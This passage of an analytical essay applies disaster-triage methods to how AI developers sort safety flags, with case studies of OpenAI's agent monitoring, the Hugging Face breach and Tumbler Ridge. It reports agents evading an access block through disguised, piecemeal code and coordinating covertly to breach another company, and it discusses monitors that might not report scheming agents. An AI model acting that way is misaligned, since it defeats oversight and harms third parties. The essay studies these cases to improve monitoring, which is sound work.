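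The psychological harm has no beginning or end, so it doesn't fit a system built around separate events. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people a week show possible signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania in their chats. A first-pass sort that spent one minute on each person's conversations would take more than 8,000 hours a week, or about 208 full-time reviewers. Gomez and colleagues recommend monitoring the rate of harm instead, as banks do with fraud, and raising an alarm when it exceeds an agreed level. A developer could use the rate to detect that a new version of its chatbot was making people worse, but would still need the sort to find individuals who need help immediately.

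The test covered only ten incidents, and the same team designed the criteria and judged the results. All ten were already known to be notable, so the test could not measure how many false alarms the criteria would raise among thousands of harmless flags.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

The most detailed public figures on a first-pass sort at an AI developer come from OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its staff use. These agents can reach some company systems, and sometimes they can read the code of the safeguards around them or try to change it. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes how the monitoring worked in March 2026.

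After an agent finished a session, the model GPT-5.4 Thinking read the whole record, including the agent's written reasoning and every command it had run. It looked for behaviour that broke security rules or went against what the user wanted. It gave each suspicious case a category and a severity level and alerted the staff who investigate, all within 30 minutes of the session's end. That time does not include the wait for a person to read the alert. Staff could not use an alert to pause the agent because the session was already over. OpenAI wanted to shorten the delay and perhaps eventually check actions before the agent took them.

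The monitor processed tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as a model scheming against its developers.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. At an hour each, one person could read them all, so OpenAI had no shortage of reviewers for these alerts. The model had done nearly all of the sorting, and safety depended on which cases it had not flagged.

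One case shows why the monitor needs the whole record. An agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and assembled a piece of code in small steps that did not look alarming alone, so a reviewer who glanced at only one step could easily have missed what it was doing. It then switched to an approach that the rules allowed. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged the behaviour. After it rewrote them, similar incidents became less common but did not stop.

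OpenAI also found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as others that nobody had reported. This is good evidence that it catches misbehaviour obvious enough for a busy engineer to notice.

It is much weaker evidence about subtle misbehaviour, which employees would tend to overlook too. The number of reports also matters, and Tarre does not give it. If employees had reported ten cases and the monitor had caught them all, its true catch rate for such cases could still be as low as 74%, because a monitor with that rate has a 5% chance of catching all ten. If it had caught all of a hundred reported cases, the same calculation would put the lower limit at 97%. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real use. In a separate test, the monitor caught every attempt by an agent to sabotage code changes,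 but the company noted that the test was easier than real work in several respects.

Less than 0.1% of the traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage, mostly from unusual or local set-ups. With tens of millions of sessions, that could still leave tens of thousands unmonitored, and the unusual set-ups may be the ones where agents have unusual powers.

Staff can also fail to act on what they see. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* quotes a summary in which OpenAI later admitted that this happened with its agents' message board.

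By October 2026 OpenAI was using more stages. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response. The first is a set of activation probes, small programs that check a model's internal calculations for warning signs. The next three are a model that reviews the session, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

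### Whether a model or a person should do the first pass

People cannot read every session. Reading ten million sessions at one minute each would keep 80 people busy for a year. A model or a simpler program therefore has to flag sessions, and the developer must choose whether a model or a person then sorts the flags into red, yellow and green.

Models have improved at a similar task. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) used a model to classify reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news and other reports about harm from AI. Spot checks suggested that the model's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. Commentary in the original reports had skewed the model's ratings, so Mylius had it rate severity from a bare summary of the harms. The same precaution might help with safety flags, where a user's dramatic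 language or an agent's plausible excuse could distort a rating.

A year later, MIT compared eight models with the two reviewers on their ten incidents. The reviewers rated the incidents separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final answer for each. Several models matched that answer on severity at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. The models did worst at assigning incidents to the AI Act's risk levels, where four of the eight did worse than chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the human benchmark on all five kinds of classification.

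These results probably make the models look better than they are. The researchers compared each model with an answer that two people had reached together, but compared each person with one other person, who may have been careless or tired. A joint answer contains fewer slips and is easier to match. The researchers also tested the instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them. Those incidents were written reports of past events, which are easier to follow than the raw record of an agent at work.

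Still, the pilot gives little reason to think that a person with one minute would sort flags better than a good model. The more serious objection is that developers monitor models because they don't fully trust them, and GPT-5.4 may share the faults of the agents it watches, especially if they are copies of the same model. It might deliberately fail to report an agent that was scheming.

OpenAI accepts that this is a risk it needs to measure, and replies that several monitors, including older models, read each session. It still prefers to rely mainly on its most powerful models, partly because the misbehaviour it has seen comes mostly from an obsession with finishing the task rather than from a longer-term aim. That reason is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI knows mainly about misbehaviour its monitors and staff have caught.

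Extra monitors help more when they miss different things. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of dangerous sessions. If their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will miss only 1%. If they miss the same sessions, the pair will still miss 10%. Older models from the same company were probably trained on much of the same text and in similar ways, so the true figure is likely to be between the two. Older models may also be less able to follow what a newer agent is doing.

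Adding a human first-pass reviewer would not solve this problem if the reviewer saw only what the monitors had flagged. Reports from employees and outsiders are more valuable because they don't depend on a model detecting anything. It would make sense for models to sort the monitors' flags and for a person to read every report from another person. A model could also sort each flag several times, and flags that come out red on one run and green on the next would be good ones to give to a person. In MIT's pilot, the most consistent model gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, and the least consistent did so 69% of the time.

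## Secondary re-triage and expert review

A category that a responder chooses in 30 seconds can soon become wrong. The man with the small chest wound may start fighting for breath, and the man who was breathing fast may calm down. By then a doctor may have arrived with a blood pressure cuff, and the number of ambulances may have changed. Medical teams therefore sort casualties again, more slowly and usually away from the danger.

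### SAVE, a second sort for earthquakes

START works best when ambulances can soon take people to hospital. After a catastrophic earthquake, roads may be blocked, several neighbourhoods may need help at once, and local crews may have to manage for two or three days before much outside help arrives. A red tag is then of little use because there is nowhere to send the person wearing it.

In 1996 the Medical Disaster Response project published a secondary triage method called SAVE (Secondary Assessment of Victim Endpoint). Local health workers with special training first sort everyone with a version of START that checks the wrist pulse. Over the following hours and days they use SAVE to divide the casualties again into those who will die regardless of treatment, those who will live regardless, and those whom the limited care available in the field could save. Scarce staff and supplies go to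 the third group.

Health workers estimate each person's chance of survival from trauma statistics, age and existing illnesses, then weigh the expected benefit of treatment against the resources it would use. One of the project's examples is an elderly person with burns over 70% of the body, who would need a great deal of care and still die under field conditions. Another is a young adult who needs only an open airway and scores 12 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (deeply unconscious) to 15 (fully alert).

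As an invented example, suppose a field team can spare twelve hours of nursing. If it spends them all on the burned patient, it might raise the chance of survival from 0 to 5%. It could instead spend two hours on each of six patients like the young adult and raise each one's chance from 40% to 90%. On average, treating the six saves three lives, while treating the burned patient saves 0.05.

The burned patient and the young adult could both get red tags under START. The table adds two people from the bus crash as if they had been hurt in the earthquake.

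| Casualty | Likely START tag | Likely decision under SAVE |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly person with burns over 70% of the body, breathing fast | Red | Expectant area |
| Drowsy young adult who needs only an open airway | Red | Treatment area |
| Man breathing fast from panic | Red | No scarce care, because he will live without it |
| Woman with a broken thigh | Yellow | Treatment area, if a splint and fluids could keep her alive until help comes |

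Re-triage divides START's red group into three, and a woman with a yellow tag moves ahead of two people with red tags. None of these decisions is final. If a helicopter arrives on the second day, the team may then be able to save someone in the expectant area.

The case for SAVE rests on reasoning and statistics rather than results from an earthquake. Many of the statistics probably describe patients who reached a working hospital, so they may overstate a patient's chance of surviving in a tent.

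An expert reviewer of safety flags could similarly ask what an hour of their time would change. It may change very little if a fraudster's account is already closed and the money is gone, or if a security control has already blocked an agent and the agent has stopped trying. It could change a great deal if a user is planning an attack for next week. But reviewers have no survival statistics to consult. Closed flags also disappear from view, whereas patients in an expectant area remain where a passing nurse can see them.

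### The British view of the second sort

British emergency services also sort patients twice. Vassallo, Horne and Smith (2017), in *Triage and the Modified Physiological Triage Tool-24 (MPTT-24)*, explain that the first assessor should miss as few urgent patients as possible and accept many false alarms. The first assessor may not be a medic. In a gun attack, it may be an armed police officer. Later, a more experienced clinician examines the patients in a safer place and lowers the category of those who don't need urgent care.

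The worry about missed patients comes partly from the London bombings of 7 July 2005. When researchers later applied existing triage tools, including START, to patients at the Royal London Hospital, the tools identified only half of those who needed a life-saving intervention. At the scenes, 64% of casualties labelled urgent were overtriaged, apparently without harm to anyone. London had four major trauma centres to absorb them, but a rural district might have coped much less well.

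There is little evidence for the tools used in a second triage stage to correct false alarms. Britain's established second-stage tool, the Triage Sort, uses blood pressure and other measurements. In a study of military patients, it was hardly better than the quick first-stage tool at finding people who needed life-saving treatment. Vassallo and colleagues call it "not fit for purpose" and report that their own first-stage tool, the MPTT-24, does better. They have an interest in that comparison, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows the best way to do the second sort.

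They suspect that simple measurements of the body can add little more. A better second stage would need a different kind of information, such as an examination of the wounds or the Shock Index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure).

Senior doctors' judgment might also help. Overtriage in London was reportedly lower where senior clinicians did the sorting, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a few sites on one day and the doctors may have seen different kinds of casualties. Vassallo and colleagues want a method that benefits from expert judgment without depending on it, since an expert may not be there.

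The Triage Sort's disappointing record suggests that developers should avoid a second review that only repeats the first more slowly. An expert who reads the same message and asks the same four questions will probably reach the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

If experts review only the flags marked red, they can correct overtriage but not undertriage. In the earlier example with 600 flags, 3 urgent ones remained among the 572 that nobody read in full, and those 3 people get no help unless their flags come up for review again.

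### What an expert can find out

When an expert opens the account of the user who asked about the school's doors, they will find the three weeks of questions about guns. A specialist in violence can judge whether those questions look like curiosity, research for a novel or preparation for an attack.

An expert reviewing an agent can read the whole session, compare it with other sessions from the same test and call the engineer who started it. The call may be more useful than another hour of reading, because the engineer knows what the agent should be doing and which tools it should have, and may immediately notice odd behaviour that looks routine in a log.

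The expert should probably choose a category before seeing the first reviewer's, because someone who opens a flag already marked yellow may look for reasons to agree. If the developer records both choices, it also learns how often they differ, which is a first step toward the outcome data that first-pass questions lack.

### When to look again

Nurses can walk round a treatment area and notice who has gone pale. Flags need software to bring them back, and a developer could set four triggers:

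- **Time.** A yellow flag that nobody has read by the end of the day goes to an expert automatically. While the activity continues, a flag that someone has cleared also comes back, perhaps daily.
- **Related flags.** Several yellow flags from one account, test or jailbreak go to a single expert, who reads them together.
- **A change in access.** An agent that was harmless when it could only edit text may be dangerous once it can use the internet or an administrator's password. The developer should reopen its old flags before granting the access.
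- **Outside news.** If another company announces a break-in, staff search recent flags for anything that might be connected.

Software can handle the time trigger with a clock, but related flags are harder to find because two teams may describe the same behaviour in different words and store their notes in different places.

### Who may lower a category

It makes sense to let anyone raise a flag's category but only a few people lower it, because a needless upgrade wastes some of an expert's time, while a mistaken downgrade can end the review. Medical triage also tends to favor higher categories. The Triage Sort ends with a step in which a senior clinician may upgrade the patient, and SALT does not require inexperienced responders to give anyone a grey tag.

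The person who lowers a running agent's category should not belong to the team running it, because that team has a deadline and will lose work if the agent stops. That person should also write down a reason and an expiry date, such as "Expected behaviour for this test, check again tomorrow", rather than simply close the flag, so that the next reviewer has something to question.

If only experts can clear a red flag, false alarms accumulate in their queue, especially when the first-pass sort tolerates many of them.

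### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Readers can reconstruct what OpenAI's staff saw and decided from the technical report the company published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents using the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no decision |
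| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test who were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a shared software service failed, another alert led responders to find that agents had taken control of it | Staff took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
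| 11 to 13 July | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach of Hugging Face | None |
| 16 to 17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A third alert led responders back to the hacking test | They began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found evidence linking the agents to the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

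The late-May observation and the June alert both involved the message board, so a trigger for related flags should have brought them together, but that did not happen. Even during the early July repairs, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

The on-call staff had some justification for their decision on 27 June, because the test was supposed to measure hacking and signs of hacking were expected. But the agents were meant to work separately, and their coordination was not part of the test. The illustrative first-pass sort would rate the flag red at the third question, because the activity was still running, could act outside its own session and was spreading to other sessions. This is weak evidence that the sort works, since its questions were written after the incident.

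OpenAI does not explain why the staff thought the test could continue. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the company published essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Their reasons matter because different explanations call for different remedies. If the on-call staff were rushed, more reviewers might have helped. If they didn't recognise the danger of agents coordinating, they needed an alignment specialist. If they felt unable to delay a test, neither would have been enough.

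There is some evidence of pressure to keep testing. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the New York Times passage, which also reports that OpenAI introduced no further security protocols after two employees complained about poor monitoring. This evidence does not show that the pressure reached the people on call.

A time trigger might have helped more than a better first decision. A mandatory daily review of the cleared test would have given staff seven more chances to reconsider between 27 June and the service's failure.

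Stopping the test in June might not have prevented the breach. Staff took much stronger action on 5 July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. The responders had repaired the service and blocked the routes they knew about, but they had not changed the agents' behavior. Restarting the tests was in effect a downgrade, and it deserved the same scrutiny as closing a red flag.

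All three alerts came on a weekend, two of them on a Sunday. OpenAI does not say whether fewer people were working then, and the dates alone can't show this.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the earlier alerts as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of them could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were. The security tool presumably raised other alerts that came to nothing, and without knowing how many, it is hard to say how much the June alert should have stood out.

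### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read the reasoning and actions of models during training and testing, whereas its earlier monitoring concentrated on staff use of coding agents. It now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.

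If the paged teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page quickly.

The company is writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, each with a severity level and a response. Its examples are attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or separate runs, and attempts to defeat another company's security. The behaviour the internal team saw in late May would count as unauthorised coordination. Employee reports are to go through the same process as monitor alerts.

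OpenAI also promises to decide who can pause a test, isolate a system, notify other companies and approve a restart. The power to approve a restart would cover the decision to resume testing on 7 July.

Some of this was still a plan in August. On 9 November, OpenAI's *Safety* page announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* committed the company to tracking, investigating and disclosing misbehaviour by its models, and came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Publication lets outsiders dispute how the company rated a case, but only if the company chooses to report it.

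### Pause by default

The 30-minute limit is a form of pause by default, a rule that stops suspect activity unless reviewers clear it within a set time. In June, on-call staff advised on whether the test had to stop, and they could let it continue because they thought they understood what was happening. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to keep the test running. The agents were in fact using an improvised message board, so the alert was true and a correct explanation of it would have been a reason to pause.

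OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But staff had already received an alert two weeks before the breach, so a lack of early warning was not the main problem. A page helps if someone is required to act on it. OpenAI also made this estimate after studying the incident in detail, and the next incident may look different.

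Software agents can also do a lot in thirty minutes. On 11 July, the agents shared Hugging Face credentials with one another 26 minutes after first obtaining confidential data from the company. The rule allows up to 30 minutes for the notification and 30 more for the decision, so agents could run for an hour before anyone paused them. It is much better suited to stopping an escalation that takes days, as this one did, than to stopping a single damaging act, which the developer has to block beforehand.

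A paused agent does nothing further, so an expert can take the rest of the day to investigate. Paramedics don't have that time, because a bleeding patient gets worse while waiting. The pause only delays a test and leaves some computers idle.

Some activities are harder to pause safely. A customer's agent might be halfway through moving a company's records, and a sudden stop could leave some of them duplicated or missing. Ending a conversation with someone who is thinking of suicide leaves that person in danger and may make the danger worse. Pausing by default best suits a developer's own tests, because the developer controls everything the pause interrupts.

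It could also wear out the people on call. If most alerts are false, staff will feel pressure to clear them before the half hour ends, and may start to accept "probably" where the standard is "conclusively". A developer could check for this by having someone else re-examine a few cleared alerts each week and count how many should have led to a pause.

### Flags that nobody will read

So far we have assumed that a person eventually reads every flag, but many flags will never be read. Like expectant casualties, they come last, but nobody knows what they contain, whereas a paramedic has at least looked at an expectant casualty and decided that treatment would probably fail.

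A developer can learn something by sampling the leftover flags, but sampling is a poor way to reach the people who need urgent help. In the example with 600 flags, suppose a reviewer reads a random 57 of the 572 left over. At ten minutes each, this takes nine and a half hours, and the chance of finding any of the 3 urgent flags is about 27%.

It is a better way to measure the first-pass sort. Over ten such days, the reviewer would find about three urgent flags on average and could estimate that the sort misses about three a day. With so few findings, the true number could be anywhere from about one to nine a day, but the developer would know it was not zero.

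When there are more flags, a sample with no urgent ones can still leave many urgent flags unread. Suppose reviewers read 300 of the hypothetical 90,000 weekly flags at random and find none urgent. By a standard statistical rule, up to 1% of all the flags, or 900, could still be urgent. To lower that limit to 90, reviewers would have to read 3,000 flags and find none urgent, which would take 500 hours.

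Reviewers can do better by looking where problems are more likely. OpenAI has described a method that uses reasoning models to search conversations for signs, sometimes unconscious, that a user is unhappy with the chatbot's behaviour. This search can find misbehaviour that users have not noticed, but it would miss a user who is delighted with a chatbot that encourages a delusion.

The Hugging Face incident suggests other places to look. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. A reviewer with time for only twenty transcripts would have done well to pick long attempts at tasks that no model had ever solved. This is obvious only in retrospect, but developers could try, as a general rule, reading the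 records of agents that have been stuck for a long time.

Counting the cases in a sample can also miss changes in their severity. After the incident, OpenAI used AI to search millions of old records from training and testing. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that the agents were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. A reviewer who sampled the records each week and counted cases without grading them would have reported no change.

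Even a thorough investigation by people can leave most of the material unread. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the incident independently. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a piece of text averaging a little less than a word), and 1.2 million fragments of files from the message board. If every transcript were only a million tokens long, one person reading full time would need more than thirty years to read them all. METR used AI instead, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and acknowledged that its AI agents were often unreliable.

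For most flags, the practical choice is therefore between AI review and no review. OpenAI tests its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and deliberate attempts to fool them, and audits current internal traffic. Recorded and simulated cases show whether a monitor detects problems that somebody has already thought of, while an audit of real traffic can reveal unexpected ones if people read some of the records themselves, including ones that every monitor has marked as harmless.

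## What it costs to sort too high or too low

Once people have read some of the flags that a sort held back, a developer can estimate how often the sort ranks flags too high or too low. Reducing one kind of error usually makes the other more common, so the developer also has to decide which error it would rather have.

### The formulas

A sorted flag ends up in one of four groups:

| | Urgent | Not urgent |
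|---|---|---|
| Passed to an expert | Hit (H) | False alarm (F) |
| Held back | Miss (M) | Correct rejection (C) |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- **Sensitivity** = H / (H + M), the share of urgent flags that the sort passes on.
- **Undertriage** = M / (H + M), the share of urgent flags that it holds back.
- **Specificity** = C / (C + F), the share of harmless flags that it holds back.
- **Overtriage** = F / (H + F), the share of the flags it passes on that are harmless.

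Sensitivity and undertriage always add up to 100%, but specificity and overtriage do not, because specificity is a share of all the harmless flags and overtriage is a share of the flags passed on. When urgent cases are rare, a sort can therefore have excellent specificity and a terrible overtriage rate.

Suppose a sort has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and 1,000 flags arrive:

| Urgent flags among the 1,000 | Urgent flags passed on | Harmless flags passed on | Overtriage |
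|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 84% |
| 1 | About 1 | About 100 | 99% |

The sort is equally good in every row, and undertriage stays at 10%. Only the mix of flags changes. If p is the share of flags that are urgent, the general formula is:

Overtriage = (1 − p)(1 − specificity) / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p)(1 − specificity)]

The Californian train crash follows the same pattern. The paramedics correctly withheld a red tag from 126 of the 146 passengers who didn't need one, a specificity of 86%, but 91% of the red tags were still false alarms.

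Trauma centres normally accept an overtriage rate of about 50% to avoid missing anyone who needs urgent care, according to *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings* (Frykberg, 2002). A developer should not copy that figure. If 20 of 1,000 flags are urgent and the sort catches 18 of them, a 50% overtriage rate allows it to pass on only 18 of the 980 non-urgent flags, which requires a specificity of just over 98%.

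The denominator of a published undertriage rate also needs checking. Frykberg and Tepas (1988), in *Terrorist bombings*, reported a mean rate of 0.05%, but they divided the missed patients by everyone who had not gone to hospital or been evacuated, most of whom had minor injuries. If a sort held back 2 of the 20 urgent flags in a set of 884, that method would give an undertriage rate of 0.2% instead of 10%.

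### Whether overtriage kills

On an ordinary night, overtriage mostly wastes money and staff time. Frykberg, a trauma surgeon, argued that after a bombing it can lead to more deaths. Most survivors have minor injuries, and if too many of them reach the hospital labelled as urgent, doctors take longer to find the few who are dying.

He collected figures from ten bombings, or groups of bombings whose victims went to the same hospital, between 1969 and 1995. Of the 1,880 survivors, 294 (16%) were critically injured. For each incident he compared overtriage with critical mortality, the death rate among critically injured survivors. The death rate among all survivors is a weaker measure of the quality of care because people with minor injuries dilute it. After the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut, for example, 7 of the 112 survivors later died, which is 6% of all survivors but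 37% of the 19 who were critically injured.

Six of Frykberg's ten cases show the pattern:

| Bombing | Overtriage | Deaths among the critically injured | Critical mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guildford, 1974 | 8% | 0 of 22 | 0% |
| Craigavon, 1970s | 20% | 5 of 113 | 4% |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 37% | 5 of 52 | 10% |
| Old Bailey, London, 1973 | 79% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Cu Chi, Vietnam, 1969 | 75% | 1 of 3 | 33% |
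| Beirut, 1983 | 80% | 7 of 19 | 37% |

Across all ten, the two rates rose together in nearly a straight line, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit. Frykberg took this to confirm that overtriage can kill people doctors might have saved.

The evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. Several of the rates depend on one or two deaths, so one more death at the Old Bailey would have doubled critical mortality there to 50%. Frykberg's figures for the bombing of an American military mess hall at Cu Chi are also inconsistent. The table behind the correlation lists one death among the critically injured, but elsewhere the paper gives three deaths among the survivors. Counting all three lowers the correlation to about 0.63.

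Distance from medical care may instead explain the deadliest cases. Beirut and Cu Chi had little care nearby, so crews had to evacuate casualties over long distances, critically injured or not. That raised overtriage, and the delay in treatment raised the death rate. In Beirut, six of the seven people who died had waited more than six hours for rescue and treatment, partly because of sniper fire, and better sorting would not have got them out sooner. Frykberg accepted that accurate triage makes less difference in such places.

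*Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong, 2007) used a computer simulation to change one condition at a time. Simulated patients went through triage and then competed for trauma bays, each linked to an operating room. Critically injured patients became more likely to die the longer they waited.

The death rate among critically injured patients rose when overtriage increased because there were more patients with minor injuries, but fell when overtriage increased because fewer critically injured patients were competing for treatment bays. Looser triage criteria can raise or lower the death rate, because staff miss fewer dying patients but fill more bays with people who don't need them. In every scenario, the number of critical patients relative to treatment capacity affected the death rate more than overtriage did.

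Frykberg and three colleagues replied the next year in a paper that used the same title and added an answer, "The Evidence Says 'Yes'" (Armstrong, Hammond and colleagues, 2008). They objected that patients in the simulation arrived in an orderly sequence, which almost never happens in a real disaster, and that every trauma bay had an operating room, although few critical casualties need surgery. The simulation also used START, which is meant for the scene of an incident, to sort patients arriving at the hospital. It included only one triage decision, whereas hospitals sort patients repeatedly and correct some of their mistakes.

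These criticisms of the model are fair, but they don't show that mortality rises in a straight line with overtriage. Armstrong and colleagues themselves reported that recent attacks in cities showed "better tolerance of overtriage" than earlier or rural ones, and they couldn't explain why. They maintained that every system has a point at which false alarms overwhelm it. In response, Hupert's team agreed that overtriage can raise mortality but said the relation is curved and depends on the number of critical patients per treatment bay.

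Asher Hirshberg, one of the four people who signed the reply, had earlier led his own simulation. According to Frykberg, outcomes in that simulation did not improve when overtriage fell from 50% to 25%.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that people with minor injuries can crowd out people who are dying, and that this depends on how much care is available. But an overtriage rate alone has turned out not to predict how many people will die. In London in 2005, for example, the rate was high but did no apparent harm.

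### Two sorts and a fixed number of experts

Capacity matters in the same way for a hypothetical developer that receives 1,000 flags a day, 20 of them urgent. Its six expert reviewers can each clear 12 cases a day, or 72 in all. If they picked flags at random, they would see one or two urgent ones a day.

The developer can choose between two first-pass sorts. A broad sort, with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, sends the experts 116 flags, of which 18 are urgent. The experts have time to review 72 that day, and if they take them in random order, they see about 11 of the urgent ones.

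A strict sort with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% passes on only 65 flags, 16 of them urgent, and the experts see all 65. It misses twice as many urgent flags as the broad sort, but the experts end up seeing five more urgent flags.

With ten experts, who can clear 120 cases, the broad sort does better:

| Experts | Cases they can clear | Urgent flags seen, broad sort | Urgent flags seen, strict sort |
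|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 7 | 12 |
| 6 | 72 | 11 | 16 |
| 8 | 96 | 15 | 16 |
| 9 | 108 | 17 | 16 |
| 10 | 120 | 18 | 16 |

The better choice changes between eight and nine experts, so one person's sick leave could reverse it. A developer should therefore count its experts before setting the sort's threshold, and reset the threshold when staffing changes. It can't make this choice from the overtriage rate alone, because the broad sort's rate is 84% whether there are four experts or ten.

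Overtriage causes undertriage once the experts run out of time. With six experts, the broad sort holds back 2 urgent flags and another 7 sit unread in the experts' queue, with the same effect on the people concerned.

The broad sort can also reproduce the simulation's odd finding that more overtriage sometimes goes with better results. Here it is with six experts on three different days:

| Day | Flags | Urgent | Overtriage | Urgent flags seen |
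|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 20 | 84% | 11 of 20 (56%) |
| Fewer urgent flags | 1,000 | 10 | 92% | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| More harmless flags | 2,000 | 20 | 92% | 6 of 20 (30%) |

Overtriage rises to 92% on both unusual days. On one, the experts find a slightly larger share of the urgent flags than usual, and on the other they find barely half as large a share.

Safety review probably needs a different measure of overload from the one used for the simulation. Hupert's team recommended watching the ratio of critical patients to treatment capacity. The developer's six experts could clear 20 urgent cases more than three times over, but they fall behind because of the 98 false alarms, which that ratio leaves out. When urgent cases are this rare, a more useful ratio compares everything the sort passes on with what the experts can clear. That ratio is 1.6 for the broad sort and 0.9 for the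 strict one, and anything above 1 means some flags will go unread.

The example treats all urgent flags as equally serious, leaves out the backlog that unread flags would add to the next day's work, and assumes that an expert who opens an urgent case will recognise that it is urgent. That last assumption appears to have failed in the best-known case at any AI developer.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not tell the police. Police allege that in February 2026 the account's owner, an 18-year-old, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, before taking her own life, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight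 Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to the Canadian government that the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was then the threshold for a referral. The monitor had flagged the case and people had reviewed it with about eight months to spare. If this was an error, it was undertriage at the last stage, when reviewers decide what to do about a case they have examined. More reviewers applying the same threshold might well have reached the same decision.

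Several lawsuits allege instead that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the problem was less the threshold than who had the power to downgrade a case, and a lower threshold would not have fixed it.

OpenAI has given reasons for setting a high bar. O'Leary wrote that the company has to protect the privacy of the "vast majority" of users, who use ChatGPT responsibly, while it looks for threats to life. OpenAI also points out that people discuss violence with ChatGPT because they are frightened by the news, writing fiction or angry. A low bar would send the police to many of them. In most cases, even those involving violence, the company prefers to deal directly with the user, usually by closing the account.

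Critics reply that banning a user from a chatbot doesn't remove the danger. The Tumbler Ridge case supports them, because the shooter had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province, where the shooting took place, has sued the company for failing to notify the authorities. Canada's justice minister warned that new AI regulations could follow if OpenAI did not act quickly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*.

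OpenAI has since moved towards its critics' position by adopting its current, more flexible referral criteria. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. In her letter of 26 February, she dated the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months" earlier, so it probably began before the shooting. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems.

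### Judging a threshold by more than one outcome

Any threshold short of reporting everyone will sometimes let a killer through. A single case can't show how often the old threshold did so, and therefore can't show that it was too high.

Suppose that in one year reviewers see 1,000 accounts that look as worrying as this one did in June 2025, and one of the users goes on to kill. Referring all of them would alert the police to the killer, but also to 999 people who would never have hurt anyone. If there were only ten such accounts, it would be hard to defend not referring them. If there were 100,000, the police would have to triage the referrals themselves. OpenAI has not published the number, so outsiders can't tell which of these situations its reviewers were in. Likewise, a threshold that happens to catch an attacker may still be a bad one.

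A simple formula shows what the argument is about. Let B be the good that a justified referral does, C the harm that a needless one does, and p the chance that the user is really dangerous. A referral does more good than harm on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that the threshold for p should be:

C / (B + C)

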